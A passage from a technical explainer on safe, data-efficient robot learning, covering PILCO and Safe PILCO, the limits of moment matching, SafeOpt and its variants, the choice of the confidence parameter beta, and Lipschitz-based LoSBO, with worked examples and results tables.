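However, data efficiency does not make any single trial safe. PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), the classic data-efficient method, learned to balance a simulated unicycle in about 20 trials, or 30 seconds of riding. The first five trials used random controls, and the unicycle soon fell each time. A real unicycle of the same design would weigh 34.5 kg and would have crashed five times before PILCO tried its first learned controller.

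### How PILCO works

*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) explains the algorithm and tests it on a standard problem, the cart-pole swing-up. A pole hangs from a cart on a track. The controller must push the cart back and forth until the pole swings up, and then balance it there. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a force of up to 10 N, which the controller can change every 0.1 seconds. A trial lasts 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps, and the controller has 305 adjustable parameters, written θ.

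PILCO starts by applying random forces for one trial and recording what happens. It then fits a separate Gaussian process for each state variable. Together, these take a state and an action and predict Δ, the difference between the next state and the current one. Predicting differences gives the model a sensible default where it has no data, which is that the state will stay the same, with a large standard deviation.

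The model lets PILCO predict a whole trial under a candidate controller without moving the robot. The first step is easy because the starting state is almost known. The prediction, however, is a bell curve over possible next states, and this bell curve becomes the input to the second prediction. Passing a bell curve through a nonlinear function usually produces a distribution of some other shape, for which no formula exists. PILCO therefore uses moment matching. It calculates the exact mean and variance of that distribution and continues with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. For a single state variable, the update is

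μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + μ_Δ

Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ + Σ_Δ + 2 cov(xₜ, Δₜ)

Here μₜ and Σₜ are the mean and variance of the state xₜ, and μ_Δ and Σ_Δ are those of the predicted change. Σ_Δ includes the model's uncertainty and the spread caused by uncertainty about the current state.

Suppose a cart is 1 m from its target, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the controller halves the distance at each step, with a model uncertainty of 0.05 m. After one step, the mean distance is 0.5 m. The variance of the change in distance is 0.05² + 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.005, and its covariance with the starting distance is −0.005, because a cart that starts farther from the target moves farther toward it. The new variance is 0.01 + 0.005 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.005, so feedback has reduced the standard deviation from 0.1 m to 0.07 m. With a model uncertainty of 0.5 m, the standard deviation would have grown to 0.5 m.

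PILCO repeats this for all 25 steps and adds up the expected cost. The cost of a state at distance D from the target is

c = 1 − exp(−D² / (2w²))

The cost is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away, and w sets the distance over which it rises. If the robot's predicted state follows a bell curve, the expected cost has an exact formula.

The last part is improving the controller. A small change in θ affects the predicted state at step t directly, through the action just taken, and indirectly, through every earlier state. The chain rule of calculus combines these effects:

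dμₜ/dθ = (∂μₜ/∂μₜ₋₁)(dμₜ₋₁/dθ) + (∂μₜ/∂Σₜ₋₁)(dΣₜ₋₁/dθ) + ∂μₜ/∂θ

A similar equation holds for the variance. The two equations together give the exact gradient of the predicted cost, which shows how to change all 305 parameters at once to reduce that cost. Estimating the same gradient by varying one parameter at a time would take hundreds of predicted trials. PILCO follows the gradient until the predicted cost stops falling, runs the resulting controller on the robot for one trial, adds the new data and refits the model.

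### Why PILCO averages over many models

After one trial, many dynamics functions fit the data. A learner that picks a single one treats its predictions as certain, even far from any measurement. The controller may then rely on a force having an effect that no trial has shown. A Gaussian process covers all the plausible functions, weighted by how well they fit. A controller gets a low expected cost only if it works under most of them.

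Deisenroth and colleagues tested how much model uncertainty matters by removing it and keeping only the mean prediction. Success on the cart-pole fell from 94.52% to 0%. Random forces rarely bring the pole near the top, so the model had to extrapolate there. Its predicted paths were essentially arbitrary and ended far from the target, where the cost function is flat and its gradient vanishes.

That explanation suggests that part of the collapse came from the gradient search. In *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics*, Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues (2017) made the same change to an algorithm that does not use gradients. It still solved the cart-pole task in 85% to 90% of runs without model uncertainty, compared with 91% to 93% with it. Model uncertainty helped in both experiments, but learning does not always fail without it.

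The uncertainty also drives exploration. The table gives PILCO's expected cost for w = 0.25 m.

| Predicted distance from target | Standard deviation 0.1 m | Standard deviation 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.999 | 0.910 |
| 0 m | 0.072 | 0.553 |

Far from the target, an uncertain state has a lower cost than a certain one because it might turn out to be near the target, while at the target the certain state has the lower cost. PILCO therefore tries unfamiliar behaviour early in learning and does so less later, without adding random noise. This saves data but is risky, because a state that might be near the target might also be inside a wall, and the basic cost function ignores walls.

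### What PILCO achieved

In simulation, PILCO solved the cart-pole in about 95% of test runs after 15 to 20 seconds of data. At the time, other methods that learned the task from scratch needed at least ten times as much data. Replacing the model's mean prediction with a straight-line approximation around the expected state made PILCO five to ten times faster, but it then succeeded in only about 83% of runs. This was largely because the approximation underestimated the variance, and the error grew over the 25 steps. On a harder task, swinging up a double pendulum, PILCO succeeded in about 95% of runs without the approximation and about 80% with it.

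PILCO also learned to swing up a real cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. With PILCO, a robot arm costing about $370, with no sensors for its own joint angles, learned to stack foam blocks using a depth camera. It needed ten trials, or about 50 seconds of movement, for each position in the tower, and 230 seconds for all five positions.

These results are more than a decade old, and failure had little consequence in these tasks. A failed swing-up leaves the pole hanging down, where it started. But Deisenroth and colleagues also report that an arm trained with an extra cost for hitting obstacles never collided with them, even during training. While the model was uncertain, its predicted positions were spread widely, so any path near an obstacle had a high expected cost and the controller kept the arm away. The uncertainty that encourages exploration therefore also produces caution when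 the cost function includes the danger.

### Safe PILCO refuses risky trials

Rather than rely on a guessed weight for collisions, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, add a check before each trial. The designer defines a set of safe states, and the algorithm uses the predicted bell curves to calculate qₜ, the probability that the robot is in the safe set at step t. It estimates the probability that the whole trial is safe as

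Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

If a controller must have a 90% probability of staying safe for all 25 steps, one that is 99.5% safe at each step fails the check, because 0.995²⁵ is about 88%.

The search maximizes R + ξQ, where R is the expected reward and ξ is the weight on safety. If the resulting controller fails the check, the algorithm raises ξ and searches again without running the controller. If the controller passes comfortably, the algorithm runs it and lowers ξ so the next search puts more weight on performance.

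Polymenakos and colleagues first tested this on two simulated cars approaching a junction. The algorithm controls one car and must get it across without a collision. They did 48 training runs of up to 15 trials each. For comparison, they ran PILCO with a fixed-weight collision penalty and no check.

| Method | Collisions | Trials | Collisions per trial | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe PILCO | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
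| Fixed weight 1 | 614 | 720 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed weight 20 | 81 | 720 | 11% | 9.96 |

A well-chosen fixed weight was slightly safer per trial than Safe PILCO. But with the check, the designer doesn't have to find that weight, which on a real car would mean crashing it repeatedly. Safe PILCO also performed better than the two versions with the larger weights. In one of the 48 runs, Safe PILCO never found a controller that passed the check, so the car never moved.

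Safe PILCO kept collisions below the permitted 10% per trial, but that limit is weak, because fifteen trials at exactly 10% risk would give a 79% chance of at least one collision. The 30 collisions amount to more than one for every two training runs. Risk accumulates over trials in the same way that it accumulates over steps, as described in the previous section.

The second test was a simulated building in which two rooms share one heated air supply. The controller had to warm one room from 15°C to 20°C without letting the other exceed 20.5°C. Ordinary PILCO broke the limit in an average of 4.5 out of 5 twelve-hour episodes. Safe PILCO never broke it, and its temperature error was almost the same (0.95 against 0.94). A fixed penalty also prevented violations, but raised the error to 1.24.

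The third test used a simulated swimming robot with limits on its joint angles. With a small fixed penalty, the robot broke the limits in 7.4 of 10 episodes and reached a best return of 10.6. A large penalty reduced violations to 0.3 episodes and the best return to 4.8. Safe PILCO fell between the two, with violations in one episode and a return of 7.6. However, each run began with ten episodes of random actions, which aren't included in the violation counts. The check can't cover these episodes because it needs a model learned from data.

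A later version of the software, described in *SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020), gave better results with a stricter limit. With the permitted risk set at 5% for a similar junction task, there were no violations, and the check blocked an average of 1.4 out of 8 episodes. Each run again started with random trials, this time five. In *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, Polymenakos (2020) notes that any existing dataset could replace the random actions. For a real robot, a recording of someone driving it carefully would be an obvious choice.

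### When the predicted risk is too low

The check is only as good as the predicted probabilities, and moment matching can make them far too optimistic. *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple system. If the state x is between −1 and 1, the next state is x⁴ with the sign of x, so x quickly shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, x stays the same.

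Suppose the starting state has mean 0 and variance 0.6. About one start in five lies outside the range and stays there permanently. At every step, moment matching replaces this split outcome with a single bell curve around zero. Each curve puts less probability outside the range than the one before, and within about five steps the variance is almost zero. In a safety check, the state would then appear almost certain to be near zero, although it is outside the range 20% of the time. A robot that usually regains its balance but sometimes gets stuck could produce the same pattern.

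PILCO also treats model uncertainty as if it were noise, as Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge. This is the same mistake as averaging the rover's possible worlds into one model. Suppose a robot drifts sideways by an unknown amount at each step, and the model's standard deviation for this drift is 1 cm. If the drift were independent noise at each step, the errors would partly cancel, and the standard deviation after 100 steps would be 10 cm. But if the drift is the same at every step, because of a bent axle for example, the errors add up and the standard deviation is 100 cm. The probability that the robot has drifted past a wall 30 cm away is 0.1% in the first case and 38% in the second.

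Some of the approximations are pessimistic. Deisenroth and colleagues describe moment matching as typically conservative, and multiplying the step probabilities tends to overstate the risk when unsafe steps cluster. But a designer cannot tell in advance whether these errors will outweigh the optimistic ones.

To replace moment matching in the check, Polymenakos and colleagues propose bounds that don't assume a bell curve. The method draws a box around the predicted state that contains the true one with high probability. It then considers every state in the box, finds how far the next state could be from its prediction, and draws a new box large enough to contain it. The risk of having left the earlier box carries over:

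P(outside box t+1) ≤ p × P(inside box t) + P(outside box t)

where p limits the probability that any state in box t leads outside box t+1. The algorithm chooses the smallest boxes that keep the total below a tolerance ε. If every box lies inside the safe set, the controller passes.

They tried this on the mountain car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over five actions, with a tolerance of 10%, the bound on its position grew from 0.02 to 0.225 and the bound on its velocity from 0.02 to 0.595. By then the velocity bound was wider than any speed the model had predicted. When they simulated 1,000 real trajectories, 91.6% stayed within the bounds, so the bounds met the tolerance and, in this case, were not much wider than necessary. Over a longer horizon, bounds that grow at this rate would soon include unsafe states, and the check would reject everything. The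 computing time can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

More importantly, the bounds cover only the error from chaining predictions together. They rely on the assumption that the true dynamics are a function that is plausible under the Gaussian process. If the kernel is wrong for the robot, as it may be for a legged one, the bounds can be wrong too. Polymenakos and colleagues left that problem, and the full combination with Safe PILCO, to later work.

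### Sampling, neural networks and world models

Black-DROPS, the gradient-free algorithm of Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, avoids moment matching in a simpler way. It simulates a trial by drawing a next state at random from the model's prediction, then predicting and drawing again from that state until the trial ends. Each simulated trial gives a noisy score for the controller. A search method called CMA-ES generates a group of controllers with slightly different parameters, ranks them by their scores, averages the best and generates the next group around that average. Noise in a single score does little harm because CMA-ES uses only the ranking.

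Sampled paths can split into separate groups, so they can represent the robot that either recovers or gets stuck. The designer can also use any reward function and any type of controller, whereas PILCO needs ones that suit its formulas. But Black-DROPS still draws a fresh error at every step, so it would make the same mistake as PILCO about the bent axle.

It needed about as much data as PILCO, finding a working cart-pole controller after about 20 seconds of data, compared with 16 for PILCO. A real four-joint arm learned to reach a target within five 4-second trials, including a random one, compared with about six trials when the algorithm ignored model uncertainty. But eight cart-pole trials took about 25 minutes of computing on 12 processor cores, mostly to make some 64 million Gaussian process predictions per trial.

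This drawback is a main reason for the move to ensembles of neural networks, which can also solve the problem of persistent errors. If a planner uses the same network throughout a simulated trial, that network's errors persist from step to step, as a wrong model's errors would in reality. The spread between trials simulated with different networks then reflects uncertainty about the robot, unless all the networks share an error.

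Robots that rely on cameras receive too many inputs for a model to predict each one separately. Latent world models, such as Dreamer, compress the observations into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. The controller is then trained on sequences the model generates. This makes good use of limited data, but a safety rule such as "stay 0.5 m from people" refers to a physical distance, which can't be read from the compressed numbers unless the designer trains the model to recover it.

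In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead predict physical quantities such as joint angles and body tilt. They first train a two-legged robot's controller and its dynamics model together in a simulator. They then correct the model with a limited batch of data from the real robot and improve the controller entirely inside the corrected model. Several prediction networks share one large network, and their disagreement helps keep the controller away from movements the model predicts badly. They tested the robot with a payload of up to 80% of its own weight and on an oiled floor, and report that it adapted competitively with conventional methods.

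In this scheme, the real robot never runs the trial-and-error part of learning, but it still has to collect varied data, because a model trained on recordings of a single controller would be unreliable for other movements. Dai and colleagues use the trained controller, slightly less trained versions of it, and versions with moderate noise added. They argue that this is safe because all of these controllers can already walk, and that the data need not cover more extreme movements because the later improvement changes the controller only a little. The argument is weakest under the conditions that motivate the method, such as a heavy load or an oily floor, which can make a controller fall even if it walks well elsewhere.

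None of these models guarantees safety during learning. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. use similar models but restrict which controllers the robot may try, as a later section describes.

### How quickly real robots learn now

The table compares learning times on real hardware. They exclude pauses and computing time.

| Robot and task | Time | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, swing-up (PILCO) | 17.5 seconds | Not applicable |
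| $370 arm, placing one block (PILCO) | 50 seconds | Not applicable |
| Four-joint arm, reaching (Black-DROPS) | 20 seconds | Not applicable |
| 12 kg quadruped, walking at 0.85 m/s (Bohlinger and colleagues) | 8 minutes | 15 |
| 60 kg quadruped, walking at 0.3 m/s (*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*) | 40 minutes | None in five trials |

The older methods look fastest because their tasks were much simpler, with at most four state variables. The HoneyBadger in the fourth row learned without a dynamics model, so a model is not the only way to save data. Its algorithm, CrossQ, was the fastest of five that Bohlinger and colleagues compared in simulation. It learned a good gait in about one minute of training time, while the next fastest needed nearly five, and it had the fewest falls. They suggest that more accurate estimates of future reward made its exploration less erratic. They also smoothed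 the random noise in the robot's movements, because jerky motion early in training disrupted learning and risked damaging the hardware.

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained the 60 kg robot with a method that adjusts the weights of the reward and the safety penalties during learning. The robot reached 0.1 m/s after about 10 minutes, with its body tilting less than 3 degrees, and 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes. At around episode 220 it began to rock from side to side and front to back, but it settled into a stable gait without falling. A support frame was set up so that it did not help the robot balance. This robot learned more slowly than the HoneyBadger and walked at about a third of the speed, so the comparison can't show how much the method helped it avoid falling and how much the gentler gait did.

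Many recent systems train in simulation first so that they need less real-world data. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports more than 100 real-world training runs on a quadruped, a fast model race car and an arm that lifts a cube. It identifies the main danger as ruining a controller that already works by continuing to train it on the real robot. The estimate of future reward comes from simulation and is at first wrong for the real robot, so early updates can make the controller worse. The remedy is to keep old data in the training set, let the estimate adapt before changing the controller, and then change the controller slowly.

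Where falls remain likely, a second robot can catch the one that is learning. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a teacher robot protects a small humanoid while it learns, detects its failures and resets it automatically. This removes much of the human labour and makes failed trials far less damaging. The teacher cannot yet support the weight of a full-size humanoid.

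## Tuning controller settings by safe Bayesian optimization

Many robots already have a controller that works, only not very well. An engineer has chosen its form, and a few numbers in it still need adjusting. A drone that holds its position, for example, may use the rule

tilt = k₁ × (position − target) + k₂ × speed

Engineers call the factors k₁ and k₂ gains. Weak gains let the drone drift, and gains that are too strong make it overshoot, oscillate and perhaps crash. Engineers usually find good values by trial and error on the real machine.

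Bayesian optimization automates this search. In each trial the robot runs with one choice of settings, written a, and a program computes a score f(a) for the whole trial. A Gaussian process predicts the score of every untried choice, together with a standard deviation, and an algorithm uses these predictions to pick the next trial. PILCO needs a model of how the robot moves from one state to the next. Here the model maps settings straight to scores, because the fixed form of the controller already deals with the motion. According to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, tens of trials may be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions. (The HoneyBadger needed unusually few.)

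Ordinary Bayesian optimization is dangerous on hardware because the most informative settings are often far from any the robot has tried. Safe Bayesian optimization adds a safety function g(a) and requires it to be at least a threshold h in every trial. For a drone, g might be its smallest distance from an obstacle during the trial. In the simplest version, g is the score, and a trial is unsafe if it scores below h.

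### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015, and most later methods build on it. The designer supplies at least one choice of settings that is known to be safe. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. For every choice a, compute a lower bound l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a) and an upper bound u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a).
2. Update the safe set. A new choice a′ joins if some choice a already in the set satisfies l(a) − L × D(a, a′) ≥ h, where D is the distance between the two and L limits how fast the score can change.
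3. Find the choices in the safe set that may be the best. These are the ones whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
4. Find the choices that may enlarge the safe set. A choice qualifies if a trial that scored as high as its upper bound would make at least one new choice safe.
5. Among the choices from steps 3 and 4, try the one with the widest gap between its bounds, and add the result to the data.

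Step 2 uses the same distance rule as Turchetta and colleagues, but for settings instead of places. A good value of L is hard to find, so *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) leaves L out and treats a choice of settings as safe if its own lower bound is at least h.

The table shows one decision under this simpler rule, with invented numbers, a threshold of 0.3 and β = 2.

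| Settings | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.96 | May be the best |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | May enlarge the safe set |
| C | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Safe but of no further use |
| D | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Not safe to try |

B cannot be the best choice, because its upper bound is below A's lower bound. It is still worth trying because its score could improve the prediction for D. Suppose the model gives the errors at B and D a correlation of 0.8. A noise-free score of 0.80 at B would be two standard deviations above the prediction. It would raise the prediction for D by 0.8 × 2 × 0.20 = 0.32, to 0.82, and reduce D's standard deviation to 0.20 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.12. D's lower bound would then be 0.58, well above the threshold. The next trial goes to B because its bounds are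 0.40 apart, while A's are only 0.12 apart.

With β = 4, B's lower bound falls from 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 to 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the algorithm rejects B. Only A and C remain, and the robot has to repeat settings whose performance is already well known. The data and the robot are the same in both cases, so whether the robot runs with B depends only on β.

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extend the algorithm to several safety functions, all of which the chosen settings must satisfy. They prove that with a large enough β, the whole sequence of trials is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that after a finite number of trials, the algorithm finds settings almost as good as the best it could have reached safely. Leaving out L preserves the safety result but makes it hard to prove that the algorithm explores everything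 it could.

### The quadrotor experiments

The first test on a real robot tuned the two gains in the rule above on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. In each trial the drone had to move 1 metre sideways, and a program scored the next five seconds for position error, speed, tilt and control effort. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which were certain to crash the drone. It started from gains that were stable but performed poorly, and a trial counted as unsafe if it scored significantly worse than those initial gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2.

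None of the 30 trials fell below the threshold, and the final gains gave a fast, smooth response. The first three trials stayed close to the starting point because the algorithm had not yet established that other settings were safe. It then took larger steps across the safe region and finally searched more finely around the best gains. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started in the most uncertain corner of the range, where the drone is unstable. Thirty safe trials are encouraging but do not show that the risk is tiny, because even with a 9% risk per trial, the drone would have had about a 6% chance of completing all 30 safely.

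The second study also tuned two numbers, but in a more sophisticated controller. The time constant sets how quickly the drone corrects an error, and the damping ratio restrains overshooting. The score now depended only on position error. When a minimum score was the only safety rule, the algorithm classified time constants as short as 0.3 as safe, compared with 0.9 at the start. Such aggressive settings amplify sensor noise, and the drone had a serious crash that ended the experiment. The safety rule failed because a drone can track its target closely and still be about to lose control.

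Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second rule: the drone must never rotate faster than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. This time the algorithm stopped before exceeding the limit. It found that more damping allowed a slightly shorter time constant, and so a better score, at the same rotation speed.

The drone also flew a circle of radius 1 metre, first at 1 metre per second. The algorithm treated speed as an extra input to the Gaussian process, so it could use results from slow flight to predict which settings were safe at slightly higher speeds. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second, and all trials stayed within the limits. At higher speeds, it would have strayed too far from the circle. The best settings at 1.8 metres per second were gentler than those at 1 metre per second, so settings tuned only for slow flight would have been unsafe at the higher speed.

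### Crossing a gap between safe regions

SafeOpt can only explore outwards from the safe settings it starts with. Suppose a robot is stable with a gain between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 8, but not in between, and works better at 7 than at any gain below 3. If SafeOpt starts at 2, it stops just before 3 and never tries 7. This is consistent with its proof, which guarantees only the best settings that the algorithm can reach safely.

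GoSafe (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) relies on bad settings usually taking some time to cause a failure. SafeOpt uses only the result of a trial, whereas GoSafe also monitors the robot's state during the trial. It first explores as SafeOpt does and learns which states the robot can recover from with settings already known to be safe. Then it tries settings outside the safe set. If the robot nears a state it might not recover from, GoSafe switches to a backup controller with safe settings and rejects the new ones. If the trial ends without a switch, the new settings are safe, and GoSafe can explore outward from them even if unsafe settings separate them from the original safe set.

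Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. Stenger and colleagues class this machine as a laboratory demonstrator. GoSafe has to learn about settings and states together, which becomes impractical for robots with many joints. GoSafeOpt, a successor by Sukhija and colleagues, instead stores the states the robot visited in safe trials and the settings it was using. During a risky trial, it looks for a stored state that is close to the current one and had a large enough safety margin to cover the difference. If there is none, it switches to the backup. Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt on a robot arm.

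Unlike SafeOpt, both algorithms require the robot to measure its full state quickly enough for the backup to take over in time. A legged robot may have only a fraction of a second between a bad step and an unavoidable fall.

### Why the usual β has no guarantee

In their proof, Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate β with a formula much like Vignola and colleagues' in the first section. It depends on B, the limit on how complicated the function may be. In their experiments, they use β = 2 instead. They point out that a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over all trials. If the model is right, settings whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold have a 2.3% probability of being unsafe when β = 2. Thirty independent trials at such settings would have a 50% chance of at least one violation. Most trials are not so close to the threshold, so the real risk is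 lower, but the theorem no longer bounds it.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb. GoSafe, for example, used a constant of 3, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4. Implementations do this because the proven values are often so large that the safe set never grows.

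If no failure is acceptable, the designer has to choose the constant β correctly before the first trial. Safety during the trials depends on β, so testing whether a value is too small means running the robot without reliable protection.

To see whether the constants cause real violations, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random score functions of a single setting and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. With β = 2, an average of 3.95% of runs included an unsafe trial, but for the worst function the figure was 28.62%. An engineer tuning one robot cannot know whether its score function is closer to the average or the worst.

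Part of the problem has a solution. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a newer formula,

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ) / δ))

where R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed by the model, K is the table of kernel values among the settings tried so far, and det is the determinant. The older formula allows for the most informative measurements that anyone could have made. This one uses the measurements that the robot actually made, which a computer can evaluate directly and which usually gives a smaller β. SafeOpt with this formula keeps its guarantee, provided that the designer knows B.

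### The number that engineers cannot supply

B has to be at least as large as the norm of the score function, written ‖f‖. This norm belongs to a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, whose members are built from copies of the kernel. Take a copy centred on each of several points xᵢ, multiply it by a weight wᵢ, and add them up:

f(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ k(a, xᵢ)

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

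(The family also contains the limits of such sums.) The kernel from the earlier step-length example has a value of 0.607 between the points 0 and 1. Two copies of it, one centred at each point and both with weight 1, form a single hump 1.76 high with a norm of √(2 + 2 × 0.607) = 1.79. With weights of 1 and −1, they form a hump 0.56 high and a dip, with a norm of √(2 − 2 × 0.607) = 0.89. If both functions are scaled to the same height, the one with the dip has a norm more than 50% larger. The norm therefore measures both the size of a function and how much it wiggles, relative to the kernel.

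An engineer may know how much force a motor can produce or roughly how sensitive a drone is to its gains. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to turn such knowledge into a number for B. Some require the exact function, which is unknown. Calculations from a finite number of its values give only a lower bound on the norm, but safety requires an upper bound.

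Guessing B too low or too high does not work well. The table shows the same experiment with the newer formula and different values of B. The true norm was 10, and the formula was supposed to keep the probability of a violation below 1%. Performance is the score of the final settings, scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible score.

| Choice of β | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Performance |
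|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

If the value is too small, the guarantee fails for the worst function. The correct value stops almost a third of runs before they make any progress, and doubling it stops two thirds.

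The kernel also has to be right. Its length scale sets how quickly it falls off with distance. If the designer chooses the wrong length scale, the true function may not belong to the family, and then no value of B is valid. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 hardware study of an autonomous race car, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that reported safety violations caused by badly chosen kernel settings.

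### LoSBO relies on a rate of change

Fiedler and colleagues respond by taking the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs only the limit L on how fast the score changes and a limit E on the measurement noise. After a trial with settings a gives a measured score y, every choice a′ that satisfies

y − E − L × D(a, a′) ≥ h

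joins the safe set. If y = 0.6, E = 0.05, h = 0.3 and L = 2, the robot may next use any settings within (0.6 − 0.05 − 0.3)/2 = 0.125 of the ones it has just tried.

The true score at a is at least y − E, because the noise cannot exceed E. The true score at a′ can be lower than the true score at a by at most L × D(a, a′). So if L and E are correct, the new settings are certain to be safe. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe settings to try. Because a bad kernel or a bad β can only waste trials, not cause a violation, the designer can adjust both during learning.

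In the experiment above, LoSBO had no violations, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs and reached a performance of 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which nobody tuning a real robot can do, and added 10%.

The designer has to know L before the first trial, because estimating it on the robot would require trials that already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving it from physics or from a detailed simulation. But if the real robot is more sensitive to its settings than the simulated one, the rule allows unsafe settings. Still, unlike a norm, a claim such as "raising this gain by 0.1 never lowers the score by more than 0.2 points" is something an engineer can understand and debate.

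A single L also has to cover the steepest part of the whole range, so one sensitive region makes the algorithm take small steps everywhere. Doubling L halves the radius around each trial that the algorithm can treat as safe, which with six settings shrinks the safe volume by a factor of 64. If a robot walks well with one gain and falls with a slightly larger one, its score may drop so suddenly that no useful L exists.

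The limit on noise has its own drawbacks. As in robust control, the designer has to treat very large errors as impossible. SafeOpt can repeat a trial and average out the noise, but LoSBO subtracts the full E from each measurement. Settings that are safe but close to the threshold can also give a measurement below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice the true limit in their tests, which makes the algorithm even more cautious.

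There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck in some special cases, although they never saw this happen. A related group has since used the approach to tune a car's steering controller.

### When a few crashes are acceptable

This caution is excessive for a robot that can fall without breaking. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt is a poor choice when a crash only wastes a trial, because tolerating a few crashes permits bolder exploration and may lead to a better controller.

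Learning with crash constraints is designed for tasks where trials may fail during learning, but the final controller must succeed with at least a required probability. Each trial shows whether the controller succeeded, and gives a score only if it did. The main difficulty is that the Gaussian process has no score to learn from when a trial crashes.

The simplest way to handle crashes is to give each one the same bad score. But if good settings score about 0.5 and a crash scores −10, each crash drags down the Gaussian process's predictions for good settings nearby, because the model assumes that similar settings have similar scores. This is a problem because the best settings may be close to ones that crash. Stenger and colleagues describe several alternatives. One is to score a crashed trial with a pessimistic prediction from the model itself, which steers the search away without creating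 a sharp drop in the scores. Another is to train a separate classifier to predict crashes. A third is to use a Gaussian process that learns from both scores and crashes. In 2021, Marco and colleagues combined this kind of model with constrained optimization to tune a four-legged robot.

A failure budget is a compromise between this approach and SafeOpt. The designer allows a fixed number of violations over the whole search, say five. The algorithm can use them on risky trials that are likely to be very informative, but must choose safer trials as they run out. Yu and colleagues used such a method on a climbing legged robot in 2022. An owner with a limited number of spare parts may find a budget easier to set than a probability. But a budget treats all failures alike, so it is suitable only if the robot can survive every one.

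### How engineers use these methods now

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on real hardware. Just over half (57) used the basic method with no extensions. Sixteen used safe exploration, ten used constraints that the robot could break while learning, and five used crash constraints. The safe methods have tuned quadrotors, legged robots, precision motors and a free-electron laser. Most practical applications still set β to a constant. Stenger and colleagues accept that this often invalidates the guarantee, but they consider the cautious behaviour it produces useful in practice. That seems fair as long as nobody presents this behaviour as proof of safety.

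The vast majority of the hardware studies tuned fewer than ten settings, whereas simulation studies often involve more than 100. One obstacle is computation, because SafeOpt has to check every combination on a grid. With 100 values per setting, two settings give the 10,000 combinations of the first quadrotor experiment, but six give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid with a variant of LoSBO called LoS-GP-UCB. Its safe set consists of a ball around each past trial, and the algorithm searches inside each ball for the settings with the highest upper bound.

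A faster search does not solve the other problem, lack of data. With more settings, the search can move away from the robot's few trials in many more directions, and a method that certifies only nearby settings needs more trials to explore them all. Simulation can sometimes help by showing which combinations of settings matter. In one project on walking robots, it reduced the search from 50 numbers to two. But a neural-network controller can have thousands or millions of weights, so safe Bayesian optimization is mainly a way to improve a controller whose form an engineer has already worked out.

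## Growing a region from which the robot can always recover

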